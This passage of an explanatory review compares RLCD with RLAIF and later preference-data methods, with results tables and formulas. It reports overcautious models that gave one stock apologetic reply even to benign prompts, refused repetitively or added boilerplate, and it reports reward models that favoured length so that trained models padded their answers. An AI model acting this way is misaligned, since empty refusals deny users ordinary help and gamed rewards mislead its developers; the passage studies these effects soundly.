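| RLAIF with labels rounded to 0 or 1 | 85.3% | 87.5% | 71.3% |
| RLAIF with both answers written under $p_+$ | 81.2% | 89.9% | 81.0% |
| RLCD's pairs with the judge's labels | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| RLAIF with worked examples for the judge | 80.2% | not tested | not tested |

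Rounding RLAIF's labels made them as definite as RLCD's, but RLCD still won by about the same margin on harmlessness and helpfulness. RLAIF's weak labels therefore can't explain most of RLCD's advantage, and the positive prompt alone can't either.

The most informative variant keeps RLCD's pairs of answers but uses the judge's labels. It lost to RLCD by about the same margin as RLAIF did on harmlessness and helpfulness, and by a larger margin on outlines. If RLCD succeeded mainly because its answers were further apart, and so easier to judge, this variant should have done much better than RLAIF. At this scale, contrasting answers were of little use unless the labels came from the prompts too. Yang and colleagues write that LLaMA-7B seems better at writing contrasting answers than at telling afterwards which is which.

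At 30B, the choice of labels mattered much less. GPT-4 preferred RLCD to the relabelled variant in 54.6% of comparisons on harmlessness, 47.3% on helpfulness and 36.4% on outlines, and to ordinary RLAIF in 60.3%, 47.8% and 35.9%. The helpfulness and outline figures are almost the same against both opponents, which suggests that RLCD's pairs were about as useful as RLAIF's for these tasks once the same judge had labelled both. Yang and colleagues did not compare the relabelled variant with RLAIF directly, so this inference relies on how each performed against RLCD. For outlines, the judge's labels were clearly better than the ones RLCD assigned from the prompts.

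The RLCD paper proposes mixing the two kinds of label for larger models. It also suggests that, with a strong enough judge, it might even be better to make the answers in each pair more similar, because a reward model can learn more from difficult pairs if the labels are right.

Yang and colleagues also tested both methods at 7B with human-labelled pairs making up 20% of the training data. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD, but in 68.9% of comparisons on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with about 85% on both without human data. Adding human labels therefore removed most of RLCD's lead on helpfulness. They didn't train a model on the human pairs alone, so the results don't show how much either method's artificial pairs added.

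### Harmless but empty answers

When RLAIF used worked examples and LLaMA-30B as the judge, it overtook RLCD on harmlessness. GPT-4 rated RLAIF's answers more harmless in 57.9% of comparisons, but RLCD's more helpful in 56.9%. The RLAIF model mostly gave one stock reply, in which it apologised, said it wasn't sure how to help, and offered to ask some questions. It gave this reply both to a user who wanted bolt cutters to break into a storage shed and to one who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta.

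Yang and colleagues blame the worked examples, which dealt only with harmlessness and so weakened the parts of the judging instructions about helpfulness. Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness may have prevented this in its models. But Bai and colleagues found that too much training made their models add boilerplate to most answers to harmful prompts, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

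RLCD failed in a similar way, giving irrelevant answers, when its prompts mentioned only harm and related qualities. GPT-4's harmlessness verdicts did not reflect this problem. RLCD still won 80.3% of comparisons with RLAIF and 69.1% with context distillation, close to its results with the original prompts. GPT-4 was asked which response was more socially acceptable, ethical or inoffensive, with no mention of relevance.

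Even with the original prompts, RLCD-7B's harmlessness answers were repetitive. Yang and colleagues took 10,000 words of output from each model, using at most the first 20 words of every answer, and measured the percentage of three-word sequences that were distinct. It was 66.4% for RLCD-7B, compared with 96.7% for RLAIF, 91.7% for context distillation and 94.7% for untrained LLaMA-7B. They attribute the difference to repetitive wording in refusals, which they say were often correct. The problem did not appear on the other two tasks, and RLCD-30B scored a normal 91.2% on harmlessness.

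Two of the paper's randomly chosen examples show the pattern. One user asks the assistant to name its least favourite religion, and another asks what shrimp have to do with insulting a maid, a topic the assistant had brought up itself. RLCD-7B answers neither question. It thanks the first user for sharing and asks both what they hope to explore or get out of the conversation. A rater who saw only one of these polite, harmless replies could not tell that the model gave other users much the same reply.

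## What have later studies found about RLCD's data and its central idea?

### Longer answers

RLCD-7B's answers to the helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens (words or pieces of words), and RLAIF-7B's averaged 35. When LLaMA-30B generated the pairs, the averages were 108 for RLCD and 85 for RLAIF. The gap fell from 83 tokens to 23 at the scale where RLCD lost its helpfulness lead over RLAIF. Yang and colleagues say longer answers may simply serve the task better, and the answers about Thomas Edison support this, but a reward model can also learn to score length itself.

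Singhal and colleagues also used the reward model they had trained on RLCD's helpfulness pairs to run PPO on a LLaMA-7B model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. PPO increased the model's average answer length from 59 tokens to 94. To separate out the effect of length, they grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards within each range. The average reward rose by 0.94 overall but by only 0.25 within ranges, so about 27% of the gain was independent of length. The rest came from longer answers, which the reward model scored higher.

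They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{120} - 1 \right|.$$

A formula based only on length gives an answer of 120 tokens a score of 1 and an answer of 60 tokens a score of 0.5. The model trained on this formula won 64% of comparisons with the starting model, and the model trained on the learned reward won 63%. With 500 prompts, a one-point difference is well within chance. The judges were OpenAI models set up to imitate human raters.

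The judges didn't simply pick the longer answer, though. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 117 tokens but won only 52% of the time. Training on the length formula without a KL penalty gave 163 tokens and a 51% win rate. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers by describing more. If so, the longer answers were better, but RLCD's 40,000 pairs added little to PPO training beyond what a one-line length formula could provide.

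The preferred answer was the longer one in 63.1% of RLCD's helpfulness pairs. The share was lower in the study's two other datasets, at 55.7% where people chose the labels and 59.6% where the labels came from website upvotes. This is unsurprising, since giving a very short answer is a natural way to be unhelpful.

Discarding pairs until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones did not remove the length bias. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs dropped from 80% to 73.1%, and the model trained against it with PPO won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained on the full data. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even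 if it was labelled as the worse one. The reward model may have learned from a small number of easy pairs to score longer answers higher in general.

The reward model can't have learned only length, because always choosing the longer answer would match 63.1% of the labels, not 80%. The training algorithm may matter too, since DPO on the same pairs raised the average length only from 59 tokens to 68.

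Singhal and colleagues didn't test RLCD's harmlessness pairs. A reward model they trained on Anthropic's human harmlessness labels slightly favoured shorter answers, probably because a brief refusal is often harmless. They also didn't train a model with RLAIF, so we can't tell from their results how much of RLCD's lead over RLAIF came from length. Comparing answers of similar length would help settle this.

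### The comparison repeated on Llama 2

Liu, Bai and colleagues compared RLCD with RLAIF and context distillation again in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), this time on Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. They first fine-tuned the 7B and 13B models to follow instructions. They used Anthropic's harmlessness conversations and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers about safety. A public reward model scored how harmful each answer was, so lower scores are better. The last row of the table is their own method, DLMA.

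| Method | Anthropic, 7B | Anthropic, 13B | PKU-SafeRLHF, 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before alignment | 9.75 | 10.04 | 6.28 | 6.05 |
| RLAIF | 9.39 | 8.32 | 6.12 | 5.13 |
| Context distillation | 5.45 | 4.15 | 3.58 | 0.04 |
| RLCD | 5.04 | 3.89 | 3.32 | −0.14 |
| DLMA | 4.69 | 3.25 | 1.92 | −1.11 |

RLCD again beats RLAIF by a wide margin, but its lead over context distillation is small. In all four columns, imitating the answers to the positive prompt achieves more than 90% of RLCD's improvement over the starting model. This agrees with the original human ratings, in which the two methods scored level on harmlessness at 7B. The positive prompt may account for most of the improvement in harmlessness, with the negative prompt and reinforcement learning adding a little. However, the scores measure only harm, so a model that gave empty answers could also do well.

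RLAIF was at the same disadvantage as before. When Llama 2-7B judged which of two answers was better, it agreed with GPT-4 on only 55.5% of pairs written under contrasting prompts. Even Llama 2-70B agreed on only 64.9%.

### Using the prompts to check the labels

DLMA keeps RLCD's way of writing pairs but adds a check on each label. The model that wrote the answers computes how likely each answer is under both prompts. If $a_1$ is the answer to the positive prompt, $a_2$ the answer to the negative prompt and $q$ the conversation, the score is

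$$R(q,a_1,a_2) = \log \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}.$$

The first term is large when $a_1$ is much more likely under the positive prompt than under the negative one, and the second term makes the same comparison for $a_2$. If we didn't know which prompt produced which answer, and both assignments were equally likely beforehand, a score of $R$ would give odds of $e^R$ to 1 that $a_1$ came from the positive prompt. A score of 4 gives odds of about 55 to 1. If the model ignored the negative prompt and wrote two similar refusals, the score would be close to zero, so the pair would be a poor example of the contrast.

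This works better than asking the model to judge the answers directly. On pairs written under contrasting prompts, the sign of the score agreed with GPT-4's choice 77.4% of the time for Llama 2-7B and 81.6% for Llama 2-13B. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the answer to the positive prompt more often when the score was higher, in 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10 and 80% of pairs with scores above 30. (GPT-4 could also rate the two answers equally.) But on the dataset's own answers, which other models had written, the 7B model's agreement was only 53.8%. Liu and colleagues think that such texts differ in too many other ways for a pair of prompts to isolate harmlessness.

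They trained the model with a modified form of DPO, whose loss for each pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m - 0.2\,R).$$

Here $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards $a_1$ and away from $a_2$, and $R$ is limited to values between −40 and 40. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. Including it gives clear contrasts more influence, because the model has to separate a pair scored 30 by 6 units more than one scored 0 to reach the same loss.

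GPT-4 preferred DLMA-7B to RLCD in 41% of Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, preferred RLCD in 27%, and called the rest ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 39% and 21%. The rescoring explains only part of this lead, because DLMA also replaces PPO with DPO. The change of algorithm seems to have mattered more than the rescoring, since on PKU-SafeRLHF full DLMA beat a version with PPO by 42% to 15% and a version without the rescoring by 30% to 17%. Writing both answers under the same prompt hurt most, and full DLMA beat that version by 53% to 24%.

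DLMA-7B also beat Llama 2-7B when the latter was given the positive prompt, by 47% to 18%. Training a model only to imitate its own prompted outputs generally can't make it better than the prompted model, so this is some of the best evidence that the contrast adds something beyond imitation.

### Combining RLCD's pairs with human data

Some developers already have human preference data and want to add to it cheaply. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) compared RLCD with their own method for doing this. West-of-N trains a first reward model on the existing preferences, samples 64 answers to each new prompt, and pairs the answer the model ranks highest with the one it ranks lowest.

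The researchers trained 11-billion-parameter reward models on half of the human data for each task, then added artificial pairs. For Anthropic's conversations, they used the pairs that Yang and colleagues had published. For summaries of Reddit posts, they prompted Google's PaLM 2 to write new pairs, asking for a "coherent" or "incoherent" summary and using nine similar contrasts. They also used PaLM 2 as the judge for RLAIF. The table shows the percentage of unseen human choices that each reward model predicted.

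| Training data | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
| The same plus RLCD pairs | 68.8 | 65.6 | 72.1 |
| The same plus RLAIF pairs | 71.1 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| The same plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5 | 66.7 | 72.3 |
| All of the human data | 71.6 | 66.1 | 72.3 |

RLCD's pairs made the reward model worse on summaries and left it unchanged on helpfulness. On harmlessness they improved its accuracy almost as much as doubling the human data did, which is surprising given how inaccurate their labels had seemed. The benefit was much smaller when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers. GPT-4 preferred the model's choice to an ordinary answer in 73.3% of cases, compared with 72.3% before the RLCD pairs were added. With all the human data, the figure was 82.7%.

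On summaries, a reward model trained on RLCD's pairs alone reached 60.3%, and one trained on RLAIF's pairs alone reached 68.6%. This fits the earlier finding that RLAIF catches up as the judge improves, since PaLM 2 was a far better judge than LLaMA-7B. RLCD's contrast may also have been too strong, because its pairs set a coherent summary against a deliberately incoherent one, while the human test pairs contain two reasonable summaries.

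Pace and colleagues call RLCD's pairs noisy and "off-policy", meaning that they don't resemble the answers the model in training would write. The off-policy criticism applies more to this experiment than to RLCD-7B, which learns from its own answers. But even RLCD-7B's answers to a negative prompt are unlike most of what the finished model writes. The criticism applies more to RLCD-30B than to RLCD-7B, because RLCD-30B's pairs come from a larger model.

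### Learning from two weak answers

RLCD assumes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is especially good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption directly, although its pairs mostly came from two different models rather than two prompts. The researchers took a public preference dataset, removed every answer from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2-3B or stronger, and trained Llama 3.1-8B on the rest. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same answers, each paired with a weaker one, raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

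In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues controlled the difference exactly. Llama 3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer, and they trained it on answers with fewer of these sections.

| Training | Average number of bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Preferring 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
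| Preferring one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The model had never seen a preferred answer with more than three sections, but it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. It learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the examples. This is useful if the difference is quality but harmful if it is something else. Length in RLCD's data looks like a milder case. The helpfulness answers in the dataset average 45 tokens, yet PPO lengthened the outputs of Singhal and colleagues' model from 59 tokens to 94. The "Thank you" and "Sorry" openings that Yang and colleagues had to suppress also fit this pattern.

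The idea also worked at a realistic scale. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, had GPT-4o choose the best answers from a pool of strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these data with pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-1.5B, always labelling the 3B model's answer as better. The 8B model they started from averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. Training it on the Qwen data raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

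As in RLCD, no judge chose the labels. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, its labels matched 80.5% of the originals, and training on them gave a score of 62.9. A good judge was therefore unnecessary in this case, because the larger model's answers were reliably better. RLCD's prompts gave much less reliable labels with a 7B model, at least for harmlessness.

Geng and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why weak answers can help. They consider a simple classifier that learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, with parameters $\theta_c$, to those of a worse teacher, with parameters $\theta_r$. On average, each training step moves the classifier in the direction

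$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one cancels the errors they share. Because the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, the difference points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The remaining errors can still harm the student, but when there are many parameters they rarely align with the student's own errors. For example, with more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of pairs of teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

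The argument relies on the assumption that the teachers' errors are random in direction. Contrasting prompts may violate this assumption, since asking for an unhelpful answer consistently shortens the text. This bias doesn't cancel out, so a model that already tends to write too much would get worse.

Geng and colleagues trained the 8B model on paired answers from 21 combinations of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the gap in quality between the two answers until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that a tiny gap is a problem, but gives less support to their worry about a large one. Pairing answers from the 72B model with those from the 32B or 14B model made the 8B model worse, perhaps because training pushed it away from answers that were better than its own.

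### Contrasting prompts in recent training methods

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related pairing to train a model to write its own grading criteria. For each question, the model writes a rubric, a short list of things a good answer should contain. A small judge scores answers against the rubric, and reinforcement learning uses those scores. To teach the model to write better rubrics, the researchers need pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They make some of these pairs by having the model answer once with the rubric in its prompt and once without, then labeling the answer written with the rubric as preferred.

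As in RLCD, the prompt determines the label, but there is no negative prompt. The pairs train only the rubric writer, which earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to score the preferred answer higher. A side effect of the prompt can still influence the rubrics, but a person can notice it by reading them, which is harder with a reward model that outputs a single number.

With these pairs, the trained 8B model averaged 68.6% on twelve benchmarks. It averaged 69.3% when Li and colleagues instead paired its current answers with answers from earlier in training, and 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. The small gap between the first two results suggests that using prompts to create contrast works here, but no better than using answers from different stages of training.

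Contrasting prompts don't seem to have become a standard source of rewards. Li and colleagues list the usual sources as human comparisons, reward models, proprietary models acting as judges, and automatic checks where answers can be verified, as in mathematics. Geng and colleagues observe that recent methods often rely on strong judges to find the best possible answers. Li and colleagues' own judge has only 1.7 billion parameters, but it uses a specific rubric.
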